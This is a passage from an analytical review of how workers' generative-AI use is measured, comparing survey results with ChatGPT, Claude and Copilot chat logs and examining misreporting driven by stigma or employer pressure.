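The number of chats about task *t* (*C*ₜ) equals the task's share of all work (*ω*ₜ), times its adoption rate among the people who do it (*a*ₜ), times the number of chats needed each time AI helps (*n*ₜ). The formula can leave out the total amount of work in the economy because it would multiply every task's count equally. The task's chat share is *C*ₜ divided by the number of chats about all tasks.

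Suppose an office handles 500 pieces of work a week, of three kinds.

| Task | Pieces of work | Adoption rate | Done with AI | Messages each | Messages | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 100 | 30% | 30 | 1 | 30 | 8% |
| Fixing a spreadsheet | 100 | 30% | 30 | 10 | 300 | 83% |
| Answering a complaint | 300 | 10% | 30 | 1 | 30 | 8% |

To work out relative adoption rates from tasks' shares of chat messages, a researcher needs to know how common each task is and how many messages it takes. Suppose translating letters and fixing spreadsheets are equally common and have the same adoption rate, but a translation takes one message and a spreadsheet takes ten. Fixing spreadsheets then has ten times the share of messages. Suppose also that handling a complaint takes one message, and that complaints are three times as common as translations but have a third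 of the adoption rate. The two tasks then have the same share. Chat logs can't fully correct for these differences because they don't show how common a task is among people who don't use the tool.

Each task's share also depends on whether the log counts messages or conversations. If the log counted conversations, and each piece of work took one conversation, the three tasks would have equal shares. The ChatGPT data count messages, while the Claude and Copilot data count conversations.

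For the survey, the economists count each worker once for every task in which that worker regularly uses generative AI, then calculate each task's share of the total. These shares don't depend on how many chats workers have or how often they do the task. An analyst who makes forty charts a week with AI counts once for that task, as does an analyst who makes one.

### How far apart the results are

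The next table gives the correlations between the sources. The rank column is based only on the order of the 332 activities, from most to least common. The last two columns give the ordinary correlation after grouping the activities under O*NET's broader headings.

| Sources compared | 332 activities | 332, by rank | 37 groups | 9 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey and ChatGPT | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
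| Survey and Claude | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Survey and Copilot | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT and Copilot | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| Claude and Copilot | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

By ordinary correlation, the logs match each other only slightly better than they match the survey. Their rankings of activities match fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.69. The two measures differ because a few very large activities dominate the ordinary correlation, and the largest activity is different in each log. The largest activity accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages, 16.7% of Claude conversations and 23.2% of Copilot conversations, compared with 4.1% of uses in the survey.

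Bick and colleagues also measured how much each activity contributes to the disagreement. For every activity, they squared the gap between the survey and a log, which gives large gaps the most weight, and then added up the results. A single activity accounts for 50% of the total for ChatGPT, 61% for Claude and 64% for Copilot.

Grouping the activities removes disagreements between similar categories. If one source puts a chat under analysing business data and another under analysing market conditions, the two will match once both activities are in the same group. The survey's correlation with ChatGPT rises from 0.11 to 0.54 with 37 groups, so much of that mismatch comes from fine distinctions between activities. Moving to nine groups adds little, and the match with Copilot stays poor at every level of grouping. The nine-group correlations are also less reliable, because one unusual group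 can change them a lot.

Some of the disagreement may arise because the data cover different periods. The survey answers run from August 2025 to May 2026, but the Claude data date from early 2025 and the Copilot data from 2024. The ChatGPT data come from an earlier release of OpenAI Signals, which ended in December 2025.

The Claude figures also needed an extra conversion because Anthropic publishes shares for job-specific tasks, not for the 332 activities. When a task was linked to several detailed activities, the economists split its share equally among them. A task with 6% of conversations and two linked activities therefore adds 3 percentage points to each, even if all the conversations were about only one of them.

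### The case of editing

The survey and the ChatGPT log differ most on "Edit written materials or documents", which makes up 15.1% of ChatGPT messages but 0.1% of the uses workers reported. The table shows editing alongside the largest activity in each of the other sources.

| Activity (names shortened) | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Workers whose occupation includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
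| Editing text | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Designing computer systems | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% | 11.5% |
| Gathering information | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| Directing an organisation's operations | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 43.0% |

Far more than 2.4% of workers edit text, but O*NET lists editing as a separate activity for only a few occupations. O*NET OnLine's *Occupation keyword search* lists it for editors, for example. In most other jobs, editing is part of a broader activity, such as preparing reports or drafting legal documents.

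Bick and colleagues think much of the gap between surveys and chat logs arises because O*NET's activities combine what a person does with the purpose it serves in their job, while a classifier usually has the text of a chat but not the user's occupation. Suppose a warehouse manager pastes a reorganisation plan into ChatGPT and asks for a tighter version. The manager would probably tick an activity about directing operations in the survey, but the same request looks like editing in the log. Classifiers can therefore assign chats from people in many jobs to activities with generic titles.

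OpenAI's instruction to its classifier fits this explanation. The classifier must choose the most applicable of the 332 activities from the user's messages alone. In one worked example, it should label the message "french revolution causes" as research into historical or social issues. A museum curator and a parent helping with homework would get the same label for that message.

That example also raises the possibility that private use inflates the ChatGPT figure. OpenAI publishes US task shares for all messages and separately for work messages, and Bick and colleagues do not state which they used. But editing is also common in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which people use almost entirely for work. *AI in the Enterprise* analysed 175,274 Copilot Chat prompts from one week in February 2026 and found that almost a quarter were requests to edit text. It classified the prompts by Microsoft's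 own list of purposes rather than O*NET, so its figure is not directly comparable with the 15.1%.

The largest generic activity differs between the logs, so generic titles do not explain everything. Editing accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT messages but only 1.6% of consumer Copilot conversations. People may use the two products differently. The counting rules also differ, since Microsoft's researchers split each conversation among all the activities it matched.

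The pattern of the gaps adds little further support for the economists' explanation, although they cite it as evidence. A few activities have a much larger share in the chats than in the survey, while many have a slightly smaller one. The same pattern appears whenever one set of shares is much more concentrated than another. No activity's share in the survey exceeds 4.1%, so no log could fall more than 4.1 points short of the survey on any activity.

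### A test with known occupations

A better test requires chats from people whose jobs are known. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), an OpenAI report, used more than 800,000 work messages from US users who had stated their role when they signed up for ChatGPT Business. The messages came from these users' individual accounts. The users belonged to eight occupation groups, including sales, finance, design and engineering.

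A classifier assigned each work message to a detailed O*NET activity, and the researchers compared that activity with the user's occupation. Generic tasks that many occupations share made up 61.5% of messages, tasks from the user's own occupation 21.8%, and tasks from another occupation 16.8%. This supports the view that the text of a chat is a poor guide to a person's occupation.

The study can't confirm the editing example, because the researchers classified editing as generic by hand. Chin and Richmond interpret the figure for other occupations' tasks as a sign that AI may help people take on work that once belonged to other jobs. But their classifier labelled messages without information about the user's occupation, so some of these messages may be about ordinary parts of the user's own job that resemble someone else's. For example, calculating financial data was among the three most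 common finance tasks in all seven other groups, and salespeople already had to work out prices and discounts before ChatGPT.

### What the survey could not have found

The survey would have missed most use of AI for editing, however common it was, because its lists of activities are tied to occupations. Editing can appear only for the 2.4% of workers whose occupation includes it, and only if it ranks among that occupation's ten most important activities.

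By a rough calculation, editing could make up at most about 2.5% of the AI uses reported in this survey, even if it really made up 15% of AI use at work. Respondents perform 4.7 of the listed activities on average, and the distribution of adoption rates that Bick and colleagues publish implies an average rate of about 20%, so a hundred workers would report about 94 uses. Editing would account for only 2.4 of those uses if all 2.4 of the hundred workers saw it on their list, did it and used AI for it.

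The actual figure of 0.1% is far below that ceiling. By the same arithmetic, only about one worker in 500, or roughly 30 of the nearly 14,000 respondents, said that editing was part of their job. Of those workers, 45% used generative AI for it, a high rate compared with most activities. The survey's share for editing is therefore tiny because so few workers said editing was part of their job.

Bick and colleagues checked whether the limit of ten activities distorts the results. They gave every worker in the Current Population Survey all the activities that O*NET lists for their occupation, and calculated how common each activity would be. The correlation with the shorter lists in the RPS was 0.88, which is good evidence that the ten activities represent O*NET's full lists reasonably well. The check doesn't show that O*NET covers everything people do at work, and most of its full lists also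 omit editing.

Work on text ranks at the top or near the bottom in the RPS depending on the options respondents are given. Writing came first on the general list used in 2024, in line with the ChatGPT data. The editing gap is mostly a result of the categories, and neither 15.1% nor 0.1% is a sound estimate of editing's share of workers' AI use.

Bick and colleagues suggest sorting chats by basic activities, such as writing or analysing data, instead of by detailed O*NET activities. Logs sorted this way can show what people ask a product to do and how the mix changes from month to month. Only the survey can show what share of workers use AI for a task, because it includes non-users, but it can't be used to rank activities that most respondents were never shown.

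Chat shares can also help estimate AI's effect on output when combined with other data. If half of all AI-assisted work is a task that AI makes 10% more productive, and the other half is a task that it makes 30% more productive, the average gain on assisted work is 20%. Total output then rises by 4% if AI assists a fifth of all work, and by 1% if it assists a twentieth. Chat logs could be used to estimate how assisted work is split between the two tasks, assuming that both take the same number of chats, but estimating the share of all work that AI assists requires a source that includes non-users.

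### Estimating an occupation's use from chats

Some researchers use chat logs to estimate how much each occupation uses AI. They match chats to tasks, then assign each task's chats to the occupations that O*NET links to it. Bick and colleagues list four labour market studies that rely on such estimates. According to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, Google used a similar approach to map nearly 15 million interactions from April 2026 to more than 800 occupations. Only 3% of occupations had recorded activity in more than three quarters of their tasks. Such figures include chats that resemble an occupation's tasks even if the sender doesn't work in that occupation.

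Assigning chat messages to occupations by task can badly misstate which workers use ChatGPT. If a researcher assigned all editing messages to the occupations that include editing, the 2.4% of workers in those occupations would be credited with 15.1% of messages. They would appear to use ChatGPT at more than six times the average rate based on editing alone, even if none of them had an account. The managers, nurses and teachers who sent many of those messages would appear to use it less than they do.

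*Working with AI* points out a related problem with matching each conversation to a single job-specific task, as Anthropic did. If a chat explaining a contract counts only as a lawyer's task, the results will not show that the same help is useful to estate agents.

The mix of users is another source of error. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, note that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer Claude conversations but 3.4% of US employment. To test how much this matters for research on jobs, they used 13.1 million survey records from 2015 to 2024 to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in occupations with more "exposure", meaning that AI could do or assist more of their work. They varied only the chat data used to calculate the exposure scores.

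Yin and Ogut's results depended heavily on which chats they used. A standard increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points in the earliest release of Claude data and 0.22 points in the latest. The estimated effect was negative with data from Claude's consumer chatbot, but positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero with data from its enterprise channel. When they reweighted one Claude-based score to match the occupations of the US workforce, the estimated effect shrank by 93%.

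They attribute these differences to who uses each product, and argue that classification errors should be similar in both Claude channels because the classifier is the same. But the same classifier can make different mistakes on different text, and requests from companies' software may look quite different from what people type into a chatbot. They also infer the occupations of Claude's users from the content of the chats, so a marketing manager who asks for a short script counts towards computer occupations. The results show convincingly that the choice of log changes the answer, but they do not separate the effect of who the users are from the effect of labelling errors.

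Reweighting chat data gives large occupations more weight, but it still doesn't measure how many of their workers use AI. It moves customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers to the top of the exposure ranking, in place of statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries. Yet in the RPS, 30% of customer service representatives use generative AI for their job, compared with 81% of computer programmers.

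Logs that include job titles avoid part of the problem. Chatterji and colleagues divide ChatGPT Enterprise use by job type and seniority, which they infer from job titles. For each level of seniority, they report the share of weekly active users who sent at least one message about each kind of task. This shows which tasks are common at each level, but only among employees who use the product at firms that buy it.

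Bick and colleagues offer their survey's adoption rates by occupation as a direct alternative to estimates based on chats. But random error in these rates can be large, because the published rankings include any occupation with at least 20 respondents. The rate for construction equipment operators is 60.7%, about three times what their exposure-based model predicts. Bick and colleagues suggest that workers in such jobs have more freedom to choose their tools. The gap could also be due to chance, since a rate of about 60% from only 20 people would have a margin of error of about 21 points either way.

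## How closely do people's reports match their own logs?

To check how accurately workers report their AI use, researchers need both answers and a complete log of AI use from the same workers. Hardly any researchers have collected both. The closest attempt covers product managers at Microsoft, but its log includes only one of the tools they could use. In *Beyond Training*, Sahni and Chilton (2025) interviewed ten Microsoft 365 Copilot users about how they learned to use it, and called for research comparing reported with actual use. Most of the evidence so far comes from students, members of the public and donated chat histories.

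### Correlation and agreement

Studies usually summarise the match with a correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose five workers have 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 chatbot sessions in a week, and compare two sets of answers they might give.

| | Logged sessions | Answers that are all too high | Answers with mixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
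| Worker 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Worker 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Worker 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Worker 4 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Worker 5 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| **Average** | **6** | **8** | **6** |
| **Correlation with the log** | | **1.0** | **0.3** |

If everyone reports two sessions more than their log shows, the reports correlate perfectly with the logs even though every report is wrong. If some workers report too many sessions and others too few, the errors can cancel out and make the average exactly right, even with a correlation of only 0.3. An employer measuring total use would be better off with these mixed errors. A researcher studying whether heavier users finish more work would prefer the reports that are all two sessions too high, because they rank the workers correctly.

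A correlation also depends on how much usage varies within the group. If a sixth worker logs 40 sessions and reports 38, the correlation for the answers with mixed errors rises from 0.3 to 0.97, although the first five workers are no more accurate than before. If everyone in a group uses AI about equally often, the correlation can be low even when all their answers are nearly right.

When a survey offers ranges instead of asking for a number, researchers can count how many people chose the right one. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) did this for TikTok, using data that participants requested from the company and donated. About 74% of participants correctly reported how often they used TikTok, but the correlation between reports and logs was low to moderate. This can happen when most people belong in the same range. If 80 of 100 people open an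 app every day and all 100 tick "daily", 80% are right, but the answers do not distinguish the 80 daily users from the other 20.

The TikTok participants were less accurate about time. For about 60% of them, the logged time fell within the range they chose, even with a tolerance of 25%. Almost all the others overstated their time, which a correlation alone would not have shown.

### Voicemail, phones and social media

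In 1995, Detmar Straub, Moez Limayem and Elena Karahanna-Evaristo compared employees' reports of how much they used a voicemail system with the system's records, and found only a weak relationship. Employees' opinions of the system also predicted their reported use better than they predicted their recorded use. This may be because people who like a tool give high answers about both how useful it is and how much they use it. Surveys that find more AI use among people with favourable views of AI could have the same problem.

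In a 2021 meta-analysis, Douglas Parry and colleagues pooled earlier studies of phones, social media and other digital media and found an average correlation of 0.38 between reported and logged use. Squaring that figure shows that reports accounted for about 14% of the variation in logged use. People may find AI use easier to remember than phone use, because typing a request takes more thought than glancing at a screen. But they may not notice AI features that run without a request.

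### Product managers at Microsoft

*Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* is the best available test of workers' reports, because it compares each person's answer with that person's log. Between April and June 2025, the researchers emailed 5,111 product managers in one Microsoft division, and 17% completed the survey. One question was "How often do you use Generative AI tools for your PM tasks?" For respondents who agreed to share their data, the researchers compared their answers with the number of queries each had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

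The rank correlation between reported and logged use was 0.37. Average query counts also differed between people who gave different answers, by far more than chance would explain. The answers therefore contain information about use, but one manager's answer poorly predicts how many queries that manager sent.

The managers' answers may have been more accurate than the correlation of 0.37 suggests. The question covered all generative AI tools, while the log covered only Microsoft 365 Copilot. A manager who worked mostly in GitHub Copilot could truthfully report daily use and have almost no queries in the log. The question also asked how often managers used the tools, while the log counted queries. If one manager sends a single query every morning and another sends thirty, both should tick "daily or almost daily", so even perfect answers would not produce a perfect correlation.

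The answers also varied little. Among managers without direct reports, 62% said they used generative AI daily or almost daily, 16% said one to three times a week, and about 4% said less often. With so many people in the top category, the survey could not separate moderately heavy users from very heavy ones.

The comparison does not show whether the managers overstated or understated their use. To find that out, the researchers would have needed to count the days each manager used any of the tools and compare that count with the manager's answer. The result also may not apply to other workplaces, because Microsoft makes these tools, gives its staff licences and encourages them to use AI.

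### Browser histories

*Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which Emily McKinley and three colleagues compared people's reports of their AI use with their web browsing. The researchers collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students at two universities and 455 members of the public, all Chrome users. AI sites made up an average of 1% of the students' site visits and 0.44% of the public's. The researchers asked only the public how often they used AI. The correlation between their answers and their browsing records was 0.329, which means the reports accounted for about 11% of the variation in recorded use.

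The 0.44% is a share of all site visits, so it can still reflect regular use. The two groups made more than 14 million visits, or roughly 14,700 per person. At that share, a person with 14,700 visits would have visited AI sites about 65 times in 90 days, or five times a week. Visits also differ in length. A person might spend an hour on one ChatGPT page and then open thirty pages in ten minutes while looking for a hotel. A few heavy users can raise the average as well. Among the students, a small number made most of the AI visits, and most students rarely used AI at all.

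Like Pew's browsing panel, these desktop Chrome records leave out mobile apps, which may explain part of the mismatch. If two people truthfully report using a chatbot 20 times a week, but one uses Chrome on a laptop and the other uses a phone app, the records would show 20 uses for the first and none for the second. The correlation of 0.329 therefore reflects both mistakes in people's answers and gaps in the records, and the study cannot separate the two.

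The study also does not measure use at work. McKinley and colleagues could see which sites people opened before and after an AI site, but not what they asked the AI to do. People often visited education, computing and professional sites afterwards. A worker might remember using AI for a report due that day better than asking it for a recipe, or the reverse, so the correlation for work use could be higher or lower.

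### Donated chat histories

Researchers can use chat histories to check both what people say they use AI for and how often they say they use it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared 24 survey respondents' answers with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link the answers to the histories, so the thesis compares two groups and cannot show whether any individual answered correctly.

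The two groups had about the same number of sessions per day and minutes per session, but the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions per week than the histories contained. The 95% confidence interval for that difference ran from 0 to 4, so the true gap could be negligible or fairly large. The survey also asked about the last seven days, whereas Voncken averaged each history over its full length. If people had used ChatGPT less when they first started, their long-run average would be below their current use, and accurate survey answers would look too high.

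The groups differed more on prompt length. The share of people whose typical prompt was a short paragraph was 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the histories, and the share whose typical prompt was one short sentence was 42 points lower. Voncken suggests that people remember their longer, more carefully written requests and forget quick follow-ups such as "make it shorter".

Differing definitions may also have contributed to the mismatch. The survey offered "one short sentence" and "a short paragraph" without word counts, but Voncken classified any history with a typical prompt of 20 words or fewer as "one short sentence". Someone who usually typed two brief sentences totalling 15 words could reasonably choose "a short paragraph" and appear to be wrong.

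The histories also contained more kinds of task, with a median of four compared with two in the survey. Coding and language tasks such as translation were each about 40 percentage points more common in the histories. Voncken counted a kind of task only if it made up at least five, and at least a tenth, of a person's prompts, so one-off requests do not explain the difference.

Classification errors might explain some of the difference. In a check of 100 prompts, the classifier labelled about 13 as brainstorming or fun, and only three of those labels were correct. Voncken's "other" category was also much more common in the histories because of how the method assigned it. Either problem could make a history look broader than it was. The thesis gives some reason to suspect that surveys understate breadth, but the evidence is weak because each group had only 24 people, most of them recruited through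 Instagram or one company's intranet.

In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared people's answers with their own histories, but for personal questions rather than work. They analysed about 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people to see how often each person asked AI to interpret someone's behaviour, judge right and wrong, make a decision or write a personal message. Participants underestimated how often they used AI in these ways, and only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent kind of use.

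Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers with four options and six or seven with eight. People may therefore know little about the mix of their own requests, even if they have a fair idea of how often they open the tool. But the researchers devised the categories, and participants may have interpreted them differently from the way the model applied them when labelling the prompts. Workers might answer more accurately if asked about categories they already use, such as "emails" or "spreadsheets".

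All such comparisons depend on who agrees to donate. In Voncken's study, 80 people finished the survey, 51 opened the donation page and 24 uploaded a history. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* found similar use among people who had already donated a ChatGPT history, whether or not they agreed to donate further data. Those who agreed had a median of 0.252 conversations a day, and those who did not had 0.259. But everyone in that comparison had donated once, so it does not show how donors differ from people who always refuse.

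### What Anthropic's survey compares

Anthropic has the largest set of survey answers linked to AI logs. In April 2026 it launched the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which it describes as a monthly survey of randomly selected Claude users whose personal accounts are at least two weeks old (Anthropic, 2026). It then linked the answers to Claude usage from mid-May to early June, sampling up to 20 sessions per person and excluding anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 respondents.

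Anthropic asked people how much of their job AI could already handle without help, averaged the answers for each occupation, and compared them with the share of that occupation's tasks that it had seen people do with Claude. The answers were consistently higher, and Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for". However, the question was about what AI can do rather than how much people use it, and the company did not compare people's reported use with their own logs.

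The gap can appear even if every respondent is right. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks and three of them, or 30%, appear in Claude's logs. A worker who does only five of the ten, including those three, would correctly say that AI can do 60% of their tasks. Anthropic gives this explanation and adds that its survey overrepresents people who use AI more. Respondents may also count tasks that AI could do but they still do themselves, or tasks they do with another company's product. The gap is therefore not evidence that people exaggerate their use or that Claude's logs miss some of it.

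Anthropic did compare individuals' answers with their logs for other questions. People who more often handed whole tasks to Claude also said that AI could do a larger share of their work, but this relationship doesn't test how accurately people report their use. The survey also supports the earlier warning about inferring occupations from chats. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions, probably in part because managers use Claude for other kinds of work.

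A company that links survey answers to accounts could check reported use directly by asking people how many days they used its product last week and comparing their answers with the log. OpenAI also linked survey answers to accounts for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), but most of the 11 questions were about whether people saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion.

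### Workplace trials with two sources

Several employers have collected both logs and questionnaires, but usually in a form that can't be matched worker by worker. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) describes a British government trial of 1,000 licences between October and December 2024. Microsoft's dashboard showed the department what percentage of licence holders were active each week, overall and in each application. The department also asked licence holders to keep a diary of every task they used Copilot for during one week in November, and 32% returned one.

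The roughly 320 diaries contained 1,424 uses, or about 4.5 per person in the week. The most common were transcribing or summarising a meeting (234) and writing an email (167). Civil Service World's *Copilot* reports an average of 1.14 actions from Microsoft's usage data. If that is a daily average per person, it comes to 5.7 actions in a five-day week, not far from the 4.5 in the diaries.

This similarity is weak evidence that the diaries were accurate. A worker who asks Copilot to draft an email and then to shorten it might write down one task, while the log could count two actions. The diaries also cover only one week and about a third of the licence holders, while the usage data cover everyone in the trial. Even if both sources had measured the same people over the same week, similar averages could hide large individual errors, as in the example of the five workers.

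The licence holders who kept diaries may have used Copilot more or less than those who didn't. About 70% of licence holders had volunteered for the trial, the department had picked the others at random, and the two groups returned diaries at different rates. The department did not weight the results because the groups were similarly satisfied with Copilot, but people who are equally satisfied with a tool can use it in very different amounts.

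Diaries also contained mistakes. When analysts checked unusually large or small time savings, they found that some people had combined several tasks in one entry, and others had entered minutes instead of hours. The department also watched a few staff do set tasks with and without Copilot. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that Copilot users took longer to analyse data in Excel and were less accurate, although the diaries had suggested possible time savings. The observed tasks were a check on reported benefits, which people can misjudge even when they remember correctly how often they used the tool.

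Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) ran a similar but larger trial across several departments, the *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. Departments supplied usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard, and users answered a survey towards the end. Figures for a whole department can show whether staff as a group report more use than the dashboard records, but not which of them are mistaken.

Some employers keep detailed logs for each worker but survey workers anonymously. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) studied engineers at the software company JetBrains, where an internal system records every request to a coding agent. The company also surveyed 412 employees about AI during the same period, but the survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match anyone's answers to their log. The system also did not record chatbot use, so the 178 of 584 engineers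 with no recorded agent use may still have used AI every day.

Small samples are another limit. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) combined the search log of a company's human resources tool with a survey about how often employees used it, but only 25 employees answered. The researchers used the survey mainly to prepare interviews, and they say its results are not statistically representative.

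## Do workers hide or exaggerate their use of AI?

Workers who remember their AI use accurately can still misreport it. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, could lead them to under-report their use where it looks like cheating or incompetence, or to over-report it where managers demand that they use AI. The strength of either pressure depends on who is asking and whether the employer can see the answer.

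### Reasons to hide it

Workers who expect colleagues to think less of them for using AI are often right. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* describes four experiments, with 4,439 participants, in which people who used AI at work expected others to doubt their competence and motivation, and others did. Oliver Schilke, who studies trust at the University of Arizona, reports that more than 5,000 participants in 13 experiments had less trust in people who disclosed relying on AI. An article republished by Stuff (2025) adds that evaluators who liked technology reacted only slightly less harshly than others.

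The software company Atlassian found the same penalty in the spring of 2026. It showed 961 US knowledge workers the same email summarising a business proposal, and told some of them that the writer had used AI. That group was 24 percentage points less likely than the rest to recommend the writer for a high-visibility project. The perception that the writer was lazy almost disappeared among participants who said their team celebrates AI. Atlassian concludes that employers can remove the stigma by changing their culture, but it did not assign people to teams at random. Workers who like AI may be more likely both to join such teams and to forgive colleagues who use it.

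*GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies* (Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues, 2025) links the concealment of AI use in organisations to the legal risks of tools such as ChatGPT. Respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) described situations in which people would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients.

*Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), an experiment on whether people punish those who use language models, points out that someone hiding their use would probably just not mention it. That is easy at work, but survey researchers ask directly, so a user who wants to hide it must give a false answer or skip the question. Many people who keep quiet around their boss may be unwilling to lie to a researcher.

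### Reasons to exaggerate it

Some employers now track workers' AI use and consider their fluency and enthusiasm in performance reviews, according to Fortune (2026). In a Howdy.com survey of more than 1,000 US professionals, described by HR Dive, 75% said they were expected to use AI at work, and one in six said they sometimes pretended to use it.

Workers can also give a false impression by staying silent about not using AI. Omni Calculator's *1 in 4 Workers Secretly Avoid AI at Work* (2026) reports that 26% of workers had avoided or refused AI without telling their manager or team. Their managers will overestimate AI use if they assume that everyone with a licence uses it.

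Workers who exaggerate their AI skills don't necessarily exaggerate how much they use AI. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that nearly two thirds of workers have exaggerated their AI skills to get ahead. A worker who uses a chatbot every day and falsely claims to be an expert in it would be in that group, but a survey would still correctly count them as a daily user.

The same worker may feel pressure both to hide and to exaggerate their use of AI. *'AI shame' is running rampant in the corporate sector* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 US workers by WalkMe, which sells software that helps staff use new technology. Among Gen Z respondents, 28.4% exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% downplayed it to others.

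When some workers hide their AI use and others exaggerate it, the errors can cancel out in a national average but still distort comparisons between workplaces. Suppose that 40% of staff use AI at both a law firm that disapproves of it and a software company that rewards it. If a quarter of the law firm's users deny using it, a survey there will show 30%. If one in six of the software company's non-users claim to use it, a survey there will show 50%. The two results still average 40%, but they differ by 20 points even though actual use is the same.

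### What changes when an employer can see

Being observed can change how much people use AI, as well as what they say about it. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to categorise images. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change their answer. An evaluator would help decide who was invited back at double the pay. The system was not generative AI, but Almog could record exactly how often each person followed its advice.

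When the evaluator could see only their accuracy, workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases. When the evaluator could also see how often they switched, the rate fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Workers switched less often even though Almog had told them that the evaluator was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in another session of the same task.

Their caution was justified. Almog later rehired some of the workers to rate one another, and each rater's pay depended on the future accuracy of the person they were paired with. The raters still marked people down for relying on AI. Following three more recommendations lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

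An employer's log can be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much staff would use AI if nobody were watching. Where AI carries a stigma, workers who know about the log may use the tool less or switch to a personal account. If managers reward AI use, workers may use it more than their work requires.

An anonymous survey by an outside organisation should weaken both pressures, because the answers can't affect anyone's career. It may not remove them, since people also like to think well of themselves. An employer's survey falls somewhere in between, because staff may doubt that it is anonymous, especially if it asks for their team, grade and age, which together could identify them.

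### What surveys of concealment count

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a joint study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, reports that 57% of employees have used AI in "non-transparent" ways. The researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, of whom more than 32,000 were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page.

The 57% combines answers to two questions, which asked how often people had "avoided revealing" their use of AI tools in their work and how often they had presented AI-generated content as their own. Startup Daily reports that 61% had avoided revealing their use and 55% had presented the content as their own. The share who had done at least one must be 61% or more, so the 57% appears to be an average of the two results.

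Both figures include people who answered "rarely". Without them, 42% had avoided revealing their use and 39% had presented AI content as their own. The second question also covers some fairly innocent behaviour. A worker who has a chatbot draft a routine email and sends it under their own name could reasonably say yes, even if all their colleagues know they write emails this way.

Other surveys define concealment more loosely or more strictly. *Third of workers coy about revealing their use of AI, says survey* (Booth, 2025) reports on an Ipsos poll for the Guardian that asked more than 1,500 British workers whether they discussed their AI use with their bosses. In *The AI Workplace Audit*, Novoresume, a company that makes CV software, asked AI users how much their manager knew about their use.

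| Survey | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG, 2025 | Avoided revealing AI use, even rarely | 61% |
| KPMG, 2025 | Avoided revealing it at least sometimes | 42% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Hid AI use to avoid judgement | 48.8% |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Did not discuss AI use with their boss | 33% |
| Novoresume, 2026 | Manager has no idea how much they use AI | 21.6% of AI users |

A worker who never mentions using a chatbot isn't necessarily hiding it, and may find it too ordinary to bring up, as most people do with a search engine. The WalkMe question comes closest to measuring shame because it includes the motive, but it doesn't separate people who hid their use once from those who always do.

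Concealment may be falling. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers are lying less about AI*, reports that the share of workers who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7% in WalkMe's 2025 survey to 32.5% in its 2026 survey of 2,037 US workers. The fall is too large to be chance alone, but the mix of respondents may have changed. Workers may also be doing the same things as before but no longer think of them as "passing off". Atlassian found in a 2026 survey of 1,006 knowledge workers that roughly three in four were open about their AI use with managers and peers, but it gives no earlier figure.

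If people are also becoming more open with researchers, surveys will overstate the growth of AI use. Suppose 40% of workers use AI in both 2024 and 2026, but one in eight of those users denies it in 2024 and none does in 2026. The measured rate would rise from 35% to 40% without any change in use.

None of these surveys can show how many people hide their AI use from researchers. Workers who wanted to hide it from researchers as well as their employers would probably say they never use AI, so the surveys would not count them as concealing it. KPMG acknowledges that its anonymous survey may still understate inappropriate use because of social desirability bias. The surveys do show that many workers admit to pollsters what they hide from their employers, which is a reason to prefer outside surveys to managers' impressions.

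### Asking students about their peers

Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tried to measure how much AI use people hide in surveys. They used indirect questioning, asking respondents about other people's behaviour as well as their own. The idea is that someone who is ashamed of using AI may deny it but still say that their friends use it.

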